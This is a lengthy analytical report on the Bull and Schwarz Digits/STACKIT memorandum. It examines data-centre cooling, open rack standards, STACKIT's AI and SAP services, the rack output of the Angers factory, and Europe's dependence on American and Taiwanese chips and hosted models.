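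If Schwarz did choose air cooling for the halls themselves, the halls could not take NVL72 racks. Spreading one rack's heat over 20-kilowatt cabinets, which air can cool, would take 12 cabinets, and the NVLink connections are too short to split an NVL72 that way. The halls would suit STACKIT's ordinary cloud servers and smaller AI machines, and the dense racks would have to go elsewhere.

Techzine's *Lidl's parent company invests 5.6 billion in new AI data center* reports that Schwarz Group has not yet settled the project's technical specifications, including the mix of chips, and still lacks final permits. The group wants to work with Rostock's municipal utilities to reuse the site's waste heat. This slightly favours liquid cooling, since water at 55 °C is easier to use for heating than lukewarm air from a server hall.

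STACKIT's existing buildings may not be able to house the XH3500. A fully equipped unit weighs 3.2 tonnes and puts about 2.7 tonnes on each square metre of floor, even with a plate to spread the load. An older server room may lack the floor strength, water pipes or electrical supply it needs.

### What open server designs would change

The partners' plan to design servers together would affect how easily STACKIT could change supplier. They want to follow the standards of the Open Compute Project (OCP), which Facebook started in 2011 by publishing its data-centre designs. OCP's Open Rack standard fixes the width of the equipment space, the height of the slots and the position of the metal bar at the back that supplies electricity. Other OCP specifications cover the outlines of main boards, coolant connectors and the small module through which an operator controls a server remotely.

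Under OCP standards, the manufacturer still chooses the chips, the amount of memory and much of the built-in software, and sets the price and the quality of repairs. Two servers that follow the standards can therefore perform very differently.

If STACKIT uses racks with a shared design, it can replace Bull's servers with another manufacturer's and keep the same power and cooling. With a proprietary cabinet such as the XH3500, a customer can choose among chip makers but has to buy the blades from Bull. Open designs would give Schwarz Digits more bargaining power with Bull. Bull could also benefit, because it could offer the same server to other cloud companies that already use OCP racks.

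Open designs do much less to free a customer from a particular chip, because software tuned for NVIDIA accelerators often needs changes before it runs well on AMD's, even in a standard rack. The partners have also not named the OCP specifications they would use. OCP has published so many that "based on OCP standards" could describe a complete rack or little more than a power connection.

### STACKIT's cloud software

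STACKIT's software divides each physical server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. The bank would order one through a web page or an automated interface and never deal with the racks directly. STACKIT's *Service Certificate* for its GPU machines mentions the web console of OpenStack, open-source software for running clouds. OpenStack would help a joint system because Bull's engineers could study and adapt it without a licence from an American cloud company. STACKIT would have to add Bull's servers as a new machine type, and the partners have not described that work.

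According to its documentation (STACKIT, 2025), STACKIT divides its GPU service into availability zones, which have separate power, cooling and local networks but may share a building. A bank that wants its loan service to survive a fire should ask where the zones are. STACKIT also cannot move a running GPU machine to another server, so maintenance interrupts the service. The bank is responsible for the security of its own virtual machine.

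Memory is a more serious concern for confidential records. Banks commonly encrypt files in storage and in transit, but a model has to work on readable text. STACKIT offers AMD SEV, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that even the cloud operator's software cannot read it, but lists it only for some machines without GPUs. The H100 GPU supports a similar technique, so the limitation is more in STACKIT's current offer than in the chips. Until STACKIT offers such protection on GPU machines, the bank would have to trust the operator's staff and access rules while the model works on a loan file.

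### What the AI platforms do

The bank's model was not trained on the loan files, and retraining it whenever a customer made a payment would be impractical. Most companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) instead. Software cuts the files into passages, and a small "embedding" model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A database stores the lists. When the loan officer asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and adds those passages to the request to the language model, which uses them to write an answer.

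A customer can already build this on STACKIT. Its AI Model Serving offers eight models, including versions of Qwen, Llama, GPT-OSS and Gemma as well as two embedding models. All customers share the same running models, and STACKIT promises in its *Service description* that no data passes from one customer to another. The choice of embedding model matters to a German bank because STACKIT recommends one only for English, while the other supports more than 30 languages.

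Shared models are cheap, but STACKIT limits their use. For the largest Qwen model, it allows 30 requests and 350,000 tokens a minute. A token is a word or part of one, and each token of the answer counts five times. If the loan officer's question includes 20,000 tokens of files and the answer has 1,000 tokens, the request uses 25,000 tokens of the allowance. The bank could then ask only 14 such questions a minute, presumably across all its staff. That may be enough for a trial but would be too few for a large branch network.

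BullSequana AI would let the bank run its own copy of a model on its own reserved machines. Bull sells the platform in two versions. Core runs language models, tracks their versions and includes RAG, which stores its lists of numbers in Milvus, an open-source database. Pro adds tools for preparing data and for fine-tuning, or further training a model on the customer's own examples. The bank could use Pro to train a model on its loan terms and forms, and pay for dedicated GPUs instead of a share of STACKIT's GPUs.

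Bull designed the platform so that a cloud company can offer it to many customers at once, even under the cloud company's own name. Automated scripts install it, and it accepts requests in the format OpenAI uses. STACKIT's model service accepts the same format, so the bank could probably move its application between the two with modest changes. In one passage of its documentation, Bull offers the platform for NVIDIA, AMD or mixed servers, but in others it promises support only for NVIDIA. This inconsistency could matter if the joint servers used AMD chips.

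Bull charges a lower subscription fee for the platform on its own servers and the full fee on other companies' servers. STACKIT would presumably pay the full fee to run the platform on its current servers, which gives Schwarz Digits a small reason to buy Bull's servers as well.

STACKIT's marketplace will already have an obvious alternative, Aleph Alpha's PhariaAI platform. Schwarz Digits' *TECH Conference 2025* (2025) reports that STACKIT began offering PhariaAI in 2025 and describes it as a kind of operating system for AI. The bank would have to choose between the two or use STACKIT's simpler shared models. It could also avoid the cloud by buying Bull's ready-made appliance, which comes with the same software. Bull's *Gen AI in a Box* describes versions ranging from four L40S accelerators to eight H200s. A customer can install the appliance in its own building within about two weeks, according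 to the same document.

A marketplace listing can also be for a service rather than ready-to-use software. On Amazon's cloud marketplace, Bull offers a project in which its staff build a RAG assistant, test it and train the users. Bull and Schwarz Digits have not said whether the STACKIT listing would be finished software, a consulting service or both. The bank would still have to supply the last layer, including the screen its loan officers use and the rules for which officers may open which files.

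### Business software from SAP

The bank, like most large German companies, may keep its accounts and purchasing in software from SAP. Under RISE with SAP, it would stop running that software on its own servers and pay SAP a subscription to run it in a cloud. The German connector manufacturer HARTING signed a long-term contract of this kind to bring together its business planning, analysis and service functions (SAP, 2026). The customer usually chooses whose data centres SAP uses.

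STACKIT became one of the options in September, after a year and a half of certification work. Schwarz Digits' *RISE with SAP on STACKIT* (2026) calls it the only European cloud of its type in the programme and says customers pay the same as they would with an American provider. Sales began immediately, but technical deployment was due to start only in November, the month of the memorandum, so the partners are planning to extend a very new service.

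Bull would most likely contribute servers with a lot of memory. SAP's current business software uses HANA, a database that holds its data in main memory for speed, and a large company's database can take up several terabytes. The biggest machine in STACKIT's public list has about two terabytes of memory, although STACKIT may reserve larger ones for SAP. Bull sells HANA systems and publishes a list of its servers certified for SAP on Linux. Customers pay the same price on every certified cloud, so STACKIT could not charge extra for Bull's servers. The servers would need to save STACKIT money or attract larger customers.

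With the business software and the AI platform in one cloud, the model could also look up a current balance in SAP for the loan officer and compare it with the terms in the loan file, without the data leaving STACKIT. The partners have not announced such a connection.

### A possible quantum link

Quantum computing is the vaguest part of the plan. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1, and could in theory solve certain problems much faster than a conventional computer. It would work as a special accelerator: a conventional computer would prepare the problem, send a small part of it to the quantum machine and process the result. Customers could reach both through STACKIT, just as they now rent a GPU.

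An easier first step would be an emulator, a conventional computer that imitates a quantum one so that programmers can test their software before they have access to a real one. Artefact, a consultancy that runs an AI conference, lists an emulator called Qaptiva among Bull's products. Full emulation soon becomes impractical because each extra qubit doubles the memory required. At 16 bytes per value, 30 qubits need about 17 gigabytes, 40 need about 18 terabytes (most of the accelerator memory in an NVL72 rack), and 50 would need about 18,000 terabytes.

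The partners have not said whether they mean an emulator or a real quantum computer, and they have not named a machine, number of qubits or task. A bank might one day try quantum methods on its mix of loans, but those methods would not help answer the loan officer's question.

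## How much computing could the Angers factory supply?

Bull's factory in Angers can build about 12 supercomputer racks a month, and Bull says it could double that rate in 2027. If every rack held 72 accelerators, the factory could supply about 10,400 a year at its present rate. Two public supercomputers will use most of this capacity until late 2027. STACKIT could therefore expect few racks before 2028, unless Bull expands output again or builds cloud racks on a separate line.

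### What Bull has built so far

Bull inaugurated its new production building on 2 October 2026, as part of a complete reconstruction of the site that began in late 2024 and should end in 2028. Builders still have to add the logistics areas, then a campus and offices, according to *Supercalcul et IA* (2026), an article by the local development agency, ALDEV. The €80 million budget covers the whole site, so the production area of 10,700 square metres cost less than that. Public grants come to about €2.9 million, according to Begeek's *Bull inaugure son nouveau bâtiment de production à Angers* (2026), a copy of Bull's press release.

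The release says that the new building doubles capacity but gives no number of racks. Bull's executives told Reuters, in a report carried by Tuoi Tre News, that capacity was six racks a month before the expansion, is 12 now and could reach 24 in 2027 if demand keeps growing. During construction, Bull promised on its web page *Our Factory and Industrial Sites* to multiply capacity "by 2 to 4", which from a base of six racks gives the same 12 and 24.

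Reuters describes 12 racks as present output, but the building had only just opened, so it is safer to treat 12 as the rate the plant can now reach. Bull has planned for a possible increase to 24, which it would make if orders justified it.

Staffing could limit the next increase. About 300 people work at the site, and ALDEV reports that Bull is considering hiring 50 to 100 more within two years. Even with 400 staff, the plant would have to complete 50% more racks per employee than today to reach 24 a month. Bull could do this with more automation or by receiving racks partly assembled at another factory.

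Testing also takes up factory capacity, because Bull runs its machines there before delivery. It aims to send 5 gigawatt-hours of waste heat a year into the city's heating network, enough for about 600 homes. Running 144 racks, a year's production at the present rate, at 200 kilowatts each for about a week would produce that much heat. To build 288 racks a year, Bull would need either more electricity and cooling for tests or shorter tests.

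### From racks to accelerators

The upper estimate is a multiplication:

racks per month × 12 months × accelerators per rack

With 72 accelerators in each rack, 12 racks a month give 10,368 accelerators a year and 24 give 20,736.

Seventy-two accelerators per rack is a reasonable figure for both kinds of rack that Bull might build for a cloud. NVIDIA's NVL72 holds 72. *SC25*, a Chips and Cheese technical article about the French supercomputer Alice Recoque, assumes that each of the machine's XH3500 racks has 18 computing blades with four accelerators each, which also makes 72. Bull also sells a denser blade with eight AMD accelerators, so a different XH3500 configuration could hold more.

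Real output will probably be lower, because some racks contain no accelerators. Alice Recoque will have a separate section of conventional processors from the French company SiPearl, according to CEA, which will receive the machine. Storage and network equipment take up space too. The calculation also assumes that the chips arrive on time and that the factory works at full speed every month.

The two kinds of rack may also need different amounts of factory time. Bull builds the XH3500 to its own design, while Foxconn would make the NVL72 systems and test them once before they reached Angers. The figure of 12 racks a month is for a plant that mainly makes supercomputers, and the same staff might finish more NVL72 racks in a month. Bull has not said whether its figures of 12 and 24 include the Foxconn systems.

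### How large is that?

The tender document for the EU's planned AI gigafactories, *CfT AIGF Tender Specifications V1* (2026), requires at least 25,000 accelerators for the first phase of a medium-sized site and 40,000 for a large one. In the second phase, the minimums rise to 75,000 and 100,000. The tender counts "H100-equivalent" chips, so a newer accelerator counts as several. A year's output from Angers looks far below these minimums by number of units alone, so the table shows how many H100s each accelerator would have to be worth for that output to reach each minimum.

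| Gigafactory minimum, in H100-equivalents | Needed at 12 racks a month | Needed at 24 racks a month |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 (medium, first phase) | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 40,000 (large, first phase) | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 75,000 (medium, second phase) | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 100,000 (large, second phase) | 9.6 | 4.8 |

The plans of AION, a French group bidding to build a gigafactory, allow a rough estimate of how many H100s each accelerator is equivalent to. According to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, AION eventually wants 200 megawatts of power and the equivalent of 288,000 H100s. Schwarz Digits' site in Lübbenau will also have 200 megawatts, enough for about 46,000 accelerators in NVL72 racks. If AION used the same racks, each accelerator would have to equal about 6.25 H100s to reach that total.

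On that basis, a year's output at 12 racks a month would be worth about 65,000 H100s, enough to equip the first phase of either size of gigafactory but not the second. At 24 racks a month, it would be worth about 130,000, which exceeds all four minimums. The conversion is uncertain because AION may be counting on later, more efficient chips. If each accelerator were worth only four H100s, a year's output at the present rate would be worth just over 40,000. All these totals assume that the whole factory works for one customer.

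The Angers factory's output looks much smaller beside the American market, where AI companies are building campuses that draw a gigawatt or more. Supermicro allows five megawatts for 16 NVL72 racks, so one gigawatt would power 3,200 racks with about 230,000 accelerators. The factory would need about 22 years to build that many racks at 12 a month, or 11 years at 24 a month.

The Lübbenau site could power about 640 NVL72 racks for STACKIT, which equals four and a half years of the factory's entire present output. Bull could therefore equip part of the site but could not fill it quickly.

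### The supercomputers already on order

The Alice Recoque supercomputer has 94 racks, according to AMD, which supplies its accelerators. At the old rate of six a month, Bull would have needed almost 16 months to build them. At 12 a month, it needs just under eight months. Bull plans to deliver the machine in stages from the end of 2026.

Bull is assembling LUMI-AI, the Finnish machine, at the same time. Tuoi Tre News reports that Bull could not have built the two side by side before the expansion. According to LUMI, the Finnish machine will use the same XH3500 design and the same AMD MI430X accelerator, and its operators plan to install it in the second half of 2027. EuroHPC JU (2026), which will own it, expects users to have access before the end of 2027. Neither source gives the number of racks.

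The number of racks in LUMI-AI can be estimated from its price. Alice Recoque's €554 million works out at €5.9 million per rack, and at that price LUMI-AI's €387.8 million would buy about 66 racks. But Reuters calls LUMI-AI Bull's biggest contract ever, so Bull's share of the €554 million must be less than €387.8 million. Bull's price per rack is therefore below about €4.1 million, and at the same price LUMI-AI would have at least as many racks as Alice Recoque's 94. However, prices may have risen between the two contracts, and LUMI-AI's price also covers storage and maintenance. A reasonable range for LUMI-AI is 66 to 94 racks, or 160 to 188 for the two machines together.

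The next table shows what that would leave for other customers in the 15 months from October 2026 to December 2027 if Bull had finished none of these racks before October. Work on Alice Recoque had already begun, so the actual remainder could be somewhat larger.

| When output reaches 24 racks a month | Racks built in 15 months | Left for all other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Not before 2028 | 180 | 0 to 20 |
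| July 2027 | 252 | 64 to 92 |
| January 2027 | 324 | 136 to 164 |

At the present rate, Bull would have almost nothing left to sell to a cloud company in 2027, and it might struggle to finish LUMI-AI on time if that machine is at the upper end of the range. The second doubling therefore matters a great deal to STACKIT. Bull says it would expand in response to demand, so a firm order from Schwarz Digits could help justify the increase.

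### Who else wants space in the factory?

Smaller public orders will take some of the remainder. Sweden's Mimer machine also uses the XH3500 design, but at about €30 million it probably needs no more than seven racks, or roughly two weeks of production. Every further EuroHPC tender that Bull wins will add racks to the plant's workload. The plant also makes ordinary company servers and quantum emulators, which are smaller products.

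At the factory's inauguration, the company also launched Open Factory, a programme that offers Bull's industrial capacity to other firms working on AI, advanced computing and quantum technology. According to Begeek, the programme aims to bring production of equipment now mostly made elsewhere back to Europe, and to help young firms move from laboratory prototypes to large-scale manufacturing. A start-up making its first quantum machines would need engineers and test space more than a large share of the factory's monthly rack output, but a foreign server maker could need much more of that output.

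Foxconn is the programme's first partner, and its NVL72 systems are the Bull product that would suit STACKIT best. DataCentreNews UK reports that Bull and Foxconn are aiming these systems at neo-clouds. A neo-cloud with a signed order would have a stronger claim on the factory's output than STACKIT, which has only a memorandum.

The Foxconn agreement could also increase the factory's capacity. ALDEV reports that the agreement includes at least €120 million of investment in France, one and a half times the cost of rebuilding the Angers site. If the partners spend part of that on a separate assembly line for NVL72 racks, STACKIT would not have to wait behind Alice Recoque and LUMI-AI, and the table's estimates for 2027 would be too low. The estimates would not change if the racks went through the same halls and test stations as those two systems.

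AION could become the largest competitor from 2028. Bull and the French electricity company EDF both belong to the consortium. In EDF's announcement of the bid, Emmanuel Le Roux says that AION will help Bull develop new hardware for AI. Bids for large gigafactories were due on 3 December 2026, and those for medium-sized ones are due on 4 February 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). A winner would have to start operating within 18 months of signing its contract.

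If AION won and bought its machines from Bull, the minimum first phase would require 56 racks for a medium-sized site or 89 for a large one, again counting each accelerator as 6.25 H100s. At 12 racks a month, the factory would take about five to seven and a half months to build them. Bull would have reason to favour a project in which it is a partner, and the French state, which owns Bull, would probably want a gigafactory in France to open on time.

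### What STACKIT could expect

The announcement published by APA-OTS links the factory to "scalable" AI infrastructure but contains no commitment to reserve any of its output for STACKIT. Any estimate of STACKIT's share therefore depends on a judgement about how Bull would divide its capacity.

The factory could plausibly supply STACKIT with between zero and 30 racks in 2027. To supply 30, Bull would have to reach 24 racks a month by the middle of the year and give STACKIT about a third of those not needed for the two supercomputers. Schwarz Digits would also have to order early in the year, because Bull needs time to obtain the chips and test the finished machines.

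Bull could supply more racks to customers other than public supercomputers in 2028. If it then builds 24 racks a month and public supercomputers still take half, the other 144 racks a year would go to STACKIT, neo-clouds, Open Factory partners and perhaps AION. STACKIT might get between a tenth and a quarter of the factory's total output, or about 29 to 72 racks a year. At 72 accelerators per rack, that is roughly 2,100 to 5,200 accelerators, which would need 9 to 22 megawatts of power.

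That would be a big addition to a cloud whose largest publicly listed servers have eight H100s. It could also serve many banks and public bodies, most of which need to run models rather than train the largest ones. But it would use only 5% to 11% of the power planned for Lübbenau. Schwarz Digits would have to buy most of the site's machines elsewhere or spread its purchases from Bull over many years.

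STACKIT's share could be higher if Schwarz Digits paid in advance. Schwarz Group has the money to do so, and orders for 100 racks a year would give Bull a good reason to hire more staff and add test stations. The share could be close to zero if the marketplace listing went ahead without the hardware plan.

Bull could answer the question by publishing how many racks it will reserve for STACKIT each year, and the model and number of accelerators in each. It would also have to say whether those racks are part of the 12 a month or come from additional capacity built with Foxconn. For example, reserving 60 racks a year with 72 accelerators each would give STACKIT 4,320 accelerators a year.

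## Which parts would still come from outside Europe?

The most expensive parts of a joint AI server would come from outside Europe. The memorandum doesn't name a chip, but the Bull product that best suits a large cloud, the Vera Rubin NVL72, depends on the American company NVIDIA for its accelerators, processors, network chips and low-level software. Companies in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the chips and memory. The European work is building the servers in the Czech Republic and assembling and testing the racks in Angers. If the United States stopped deliveries, STACKIT could keep running its existing racks, but it could not add more and would slowly run out of spare parts.

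### From the chip design to the finished rack

| Step | Company | Where | European substitute today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of accelerators and processors | NVIDIA | Mainly the United States | None for the accelerators |
| Making the chips | TSMC | Mainly Taiwan | None |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Mainly East Asia | None |
| Network inside and between racks | NVIDIA | Designed in the United States and Israel | Bull's BXI, between racks only |
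| Firmware, drivers and programming tools | NVIDIA | Mainly the United States | None for NVIDIA chips |
| Building servers, first tests | Foxconn (Taiwanese) | Czech Republic | Already in Europe |
| Assembly, integration, final tests | Bull | Angers, France | Already European |

An NVL72 contains 72 Rubin accelerators and 36 Vera processors. NVIDIA designs both but owns no chip factory, so it pays the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. Each accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside it so that data travels only millimetres. Almost all of this memory comes from two South Korean companies and one American one.

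The bank ING estimates that Europe has about 8% of the world's chip-making capacity (cited in Bull, 2026). Much of that capacity makes older kinds of chip for carmakers and industrial companies, so the figure overstates what Europe could contribute to an AI server. TSMC is building a factory in Dresden, but it will use processes several generations behind the one TSMC uses for Rubin. Intel makes more advanced chips in Ireland, but NVIDIA would have to redesign its accelerators to have them made there.

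TSMC also depends on Europe, because it prints the finest details of its chips with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. European governments could threaten to withhold those machines in a trade dispute, but the threat would be hard to carry out. Existing machines would keep working for some time, Europe would hurt its own chip supply, and ASML needs American components.

Software is a less visible dependence. Programmers usually write for NVIDIA accelerators with CUDA, NVIDIA's programming tools. Below CUDA are the drivers, which connect the chip to the operating system, and the firmware, which runs on the chip. NVIDIA has published part of its driver code, but the chips accept only firmware that carries NVIDIA's digital signature. Bull's engineers therefore could not install their own fix for a security hole in the firmware.

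Most of the money also goes to the chip supplier. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that the board holding eight H100 accelerators accounted for about $195,000, or 72%, of the roughly $269,000 cost of an NVIDIA server. Assembly and testing cost about $1,500, less than 1%. The proportions will differ for an NVL72, which has more cooling and network equipment, but NVIDIA also supplies that rack's main processors and network chips. A European assembler therefore adds little to the machine's value, even if it does all the assembly and testing.

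### What Bull and Foxconn do in Europe

Bull announced its partnership with Foxconn on 1 June 2026. Foxconn is the world's largest contract manufacturer of electronics, with annual revenue of about $260 billion, several hundred times Bull's. Bull contributes system design, installation and sales, and Foxconn contributes mass production and its buying power with component suppliers. The companies do not say how they will split the initial investment of more than €120 million in France.

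Foxconn will do its share of the work at its factories in Pardubice. The partners plan to sell single servers and complete racks to customers inside and outside Europe. On 17 June they named the NVL72 as their first product, and Bull said other chip architectures would follow "over time".

Supporters argue that this work makes Europe's supply more dependable. Damien Lucas, chief executive of the French cloud company Scaleway, said that Bull was bringing "a more European alternative" to the market for the latest AI servers. Arnaud Bertrand, chief technology officer of Outscale, another French cloud company, called the result a resilient, end-to-end European supply chain. Lucas's description is accurate, but the chain is not European from end to end, because it begins with American designs and Taiwanese chips.

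Local assembly still has practical benefits. A finished rack weighs tonnes and contains thousands of connections that can fail, so it helps to test it within a day or two's drive of the customer. Engineers who assemble and test racks also learn how to diagnose and repair them, and Bull would probably keep spare parts nearby. If another supplier released a better accelerator, Bull would have the staff and test equipment to build a machine around it. Switching would be much harder if Europe had only ever bought finished racks from abroad.

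The saving in distance is smaller than it sounds. Pardubice is about 240 kilometres from Schwarz Digits' site in Lübbenau, but a rack bound for that site would first travel more than 1,200 kilometres west to Angers, then almost as far back east. The chips would already have come from Asia. A French assembly line protects customers against late shipments of finished racks, but not against a shortage of accelerators.

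American export rules also apply to advanced accelerator chips wherever they are made, and to their resale from one foreign country to another. Assembling the racks in France would not exempt Bull's planned sales to India and Latin America from these rules.

### Three kinds of cut-off

The effect of a cut-off depends on what the foreign supplier stops providing. The table shows the consequences for the bank from the earlier example, which wants to ask a language model questions about its loan files.

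| What stops | Effect on the bank | How quickly | Best protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries of new chips | The service runs but cannot grow | Months | Ordering early, a second chip supplier |
| Updates and repairs | The service becomes less secure and loses capacity | Months to years | Spare parts, open-source software |
| Access to a model on someone else's servers | The service stops | At once | A copy of a model on servers in Europe |

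#### New chips

The United States once stopped shipping supercomputers to France's nuclear agency. A more recent American rule could have affected Bull's planned route through the Czech Republic. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. It exempted 18 allies, including France and Germany, but not the Czech Republic. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with its main limits. If the rule had remained, suppliers might have needed American permission to send accelerators to Pardubice, even for servers bound for Germany.

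Most of Schwarz Digits' planned AI capacity does not exist yet, so a halt in accelerator deliveries would hurt it more than it would hurt a cloud company with a finished data centre. Schwarz Digits could stockpile accelerators, but they are expensive and lose value quickly as NVIDIA releases new generations.

#### Updates and repairs

A ban on repairs would take longer to do damage. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 220 interruptions caused by faulty accelerators or their memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. That is a rate of about nine a year for every 100 accelerators. If each fault destroyed a chip and the operator had no spares, about three quarters of its accelerators would still be working after three years. The real loss would probably be smaller, because some faulty chips work again after a restart.

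Security would probably become a problem sooner than broken hardware. Researchers regularly find vulnerabilities in drivers and firmware, and a bank may not be allowed to run software that nobody can fix. An immediate remote shutdown looks less likely. NVIDIA said in August 2025 that its accelerators contain no "kill switch", though customers cannot fully verify this because they cannot inspect all of the firmware.

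#### Access to a hosted model

The American government can quickly cut off access to a hosted model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the outcome as licensing in practice, although the government had said it was not requiring licences.

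Running the models in an American cloud company's data centre in Frankfurt would not have helped, because the developer itself had to withdraw them. A bank that had built its loan assistant on one of them would have had to switch to another model, test its answers again and perhaps get new approval from its risk department, and nineteen days is a short time for that work.

The Bull and Schwarz Digits plan offers its best protection in such a case. The models that STACKIT serves, including Llama and Qwen, have weights that anyone can download. STACKIT already has the files, so the developers cannot switch off its copies. But most of the developers are American or Chinese, and they could stop publishing new versions. The bank's assistant would then keep working but gradually fall behind its competitors' assistants.

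Bull and Foxconn announced their partnership eleven days before the order, so the order did not cause it, though it may have made European customers more interested in running models themselves. When Lucas praised the NVL72 plan on 17 June, five days after the order, he said that Scaleway wanted both immunity from foreign laws and fewer technological dependencies, but he did not mention Anthropic.

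### American software on STACKIT

STACKIT builds its cloud on OpenStack, which leaves it fairly independent of any one supplier. The OpenInfra Foundation's *Meet STACKIT GmbH & Co. KG* (2025) presents this choice as a way to avoid being tied to a vendor. Many of OpenStack's contributors are American, and if they stopped contributing, STACKIT would have to maintain more of the code itself.

STACKIT also sells products whose code it does not control. In September 2026 Schwarz Digits announced that it was adding Snowflake, an American platform for storing and analysing company data, and the German data company Celonis. In *Newest Press Releases*, Schwarz Digits calls this "freedom of choice" between European and global suppliers. It used the same phrase in March to defend a partnership with the American security firm CrowdStrike, and argued that Europe needed such products to compete.

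The products differ in how much STACKIT controls:

- **Zscaler** checks the identity of users and devices before letting them reach a company's systems. Under a July agreement, STACKIT runs the platform in German data centres and also handles its management and support, according to Schwarz Digits (2026). If Zscaler stopped cooperating, the installed system might go on working, but STACKIT would need another source of updates and information on new threats.
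- **CrowdStrike's Falcon** looks for attacks on computers and cloud systems. CrowdStrike (2026) says the version on STACKIT operates fully within the EU. Local operation does not remove the need to trust the supplier's updates. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, without any government order.
- **Snowflake** is the least clear case. In January, Snowflake (2026) described its platform as running on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It also lets customers keep data in storage that they manage themselves. A product that keeps files on STACKIT but processes them on Amazon's cloud would depend on two American companies. A full installation on STACKIT's servers would depend on one, so customers should ask which they are buying.

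STACKIT sells Google Workspace, a package of email, calendar and office programs, to public bodies and to companies with more than 1,000 desk workers. The user's device encrypts sensitive content before sending it to Google, and STACKIT keeps the keys in Germany. Customers can also pay for a copy of their data stored in Germany and an emergency system based on open-source software. An organisation that bought both could keep working if Google's service stopped, although its staff would suddenly have to switch programs.

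Encryption alone would not provide this protection. It may stop Google from reading a document, but it cannot make Google keep the service running. STACKIT also advertises Google's AI model, Gemini, as part of Workspace, and Gemini cannot summarise a document that has been encrypted so that Google cannot read it. Gemini is also a hosted model, so the American government could order Google to withdraw it, as it did with Anthropic's models.

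Customers can avoid most of this software. In a 2025 presentation, Schwarz Digits showed STACKIT's own services, including virtual machines, storage and AI model serving, separately from the marketplace. The loan assistant needs only STACKIT's own services. For office software, a public body could choose openDesk, an open-source package from ZenDiS, the German government's centre for digital sovereignty. In October, STACKIT became the first approved provider in the openDesk partner programme.

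Schwarz Group, which owns STACKIT, runs its offices on Google Workspace, and its companies are consolidating their cybersecurity on CrowdStrike's platform. Customers cannot choose what the group uses, and losing either product could disrupt the group even if a customer had bought nothing American. This dependence also benefits customers by giving STACKIT a strong reason to make its emergency systems work.

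### What could replace NVIDIA's chips?

AMD's accelerators are the only alternative to NVIDIA's that Bull already sells for large AI systems. Bull's engineers will gain experience with them at scale from LUMI-AI and Alice Recoque. Much of AMD's programming software is open source, so outsiders can study and repair it more easily. A second supplier could give STACKIT lower prices and shorter waits when NVIDIA's chips are scarce.

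AMD would not help much in a political cut-off. It is also an American company, subject to the same export rules, and TSMC makes its accelerators. An order from Washington or a blockade of Taiwan could stop both suppliers at once.

SiPearl is the best-known European candidate, but its first product, Rhea1, is a general-purpose processor with 80 cores, designed for supercomputers. Rhea1 could prepare data or run scientific programs, but it is far too slow at the arithmetic of large AI models to replace an accelerator. SiPearl finished the design in 2025, several years later than first planned. It relies on TSMC to make the chip and on the British company Arm for the design of its cores.

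Some European start-ups make accelerators. Axelera AI, a Dutch company, sells Metis, a small chip that mainly analyses images in cameras, shops and factories, and it has announced larger chips. It is also working with the Spanish company Openchip and others in DARE, a €240 million European project to develop processors and accelerators for supercomputers. VSORA, near Paris, has designed a data-centre chip called Jotunn8 for running finished models, with first deliveries planned for 2026. None of these companies has yet shown that it can supply thousands of accelerators for training large models, and none has NVIDIA's range of software.

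VSORA's type of chip could be the most useful to STACKIT in the next few years. Most banks and public bodies will run models rather than train them, and a chip for running models can be simpler. STACKIT could test a few servers with these chips on one of its popular models and compare the cost per answer with that of its H100s. If the results were good and STACKIT adopted the chips, customers of the shared model service would not need to change their programs, because they send requests to STACKIT and never deal with the chip. STACKIT's engineers would have to adapt each model, which is difficult.

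The partnership with Fujitsu adds another hardware supplier. According to *Souveräne Cloud* (manage it, 2026), the companies plan joint pilot projects and want to coordinate cloud use, computing capacity and hardware spending. Fujitsu is developing its own processor, MONAKA, for 2027, but it is also a general-purpose chip and TSMC will make it. STACKIT would gain some protection against problems at Bull but would still need accelerators from NVIDIA or AMD.

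Schwarz Digits cannot buy a European replacement for Nvidia's NVL72 in late 2026. If one of Europe's chip start-ups succeeds, its design could reduce Schwarz Digits' dependence on American companies within a few years. Ending the dependence on Taiwan would take much longer, because Europe would also need an advanced chip factory, a source of high-bandwidth memory and enough customers to sustain both.

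### Does the word "sovereign" mislead?

Critics can object that systems labelled sovereign still use foreign chips. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, makes this point about the EU's much larger programme, which is meant to reduce dependence on the United States but will still use American chips. The objection applies equally to Bull and Schwarz Digits. A hospital director who reads that a system is sovereign may reasonably assume that no foreign government can interfere with it. STACKIT's *Facts, Company Information, and Certifications at a Glance* encourages this impression by describing the company's own complete technology stack, from the data centre to the managed services, without mentioning the chips in the data centre.

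Defenders reply that control is a matter of degree. No country makes every part of an advanced computer, and even the United States relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. If sovereignty required making every part at home, no country would be sovereign, and the word would not help a customer choose between a German cloud and an American one. That choice matters, as the three kinds of cut-off show. A bank that runs a downloaded model on STACKIT's servers is much safer from a sudden cut-off than one that sends every question to California, even if both rely on NVIDIA.

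Schwarz Digits has adopted this view in its grading system, the European Sovereign Stack Standard, presented in April 2026. The system uses more than 100 criteria to place IT services on one of four levels: Basic, Initial, Advanced and Future-Proof. Schwarz Digits (2026) describes even the highest level as "almost complete" digital autonomy. The company says it uses the standard to classify the partner products available through STACKIT, which should help customers compare Zscaler with a European competitor.

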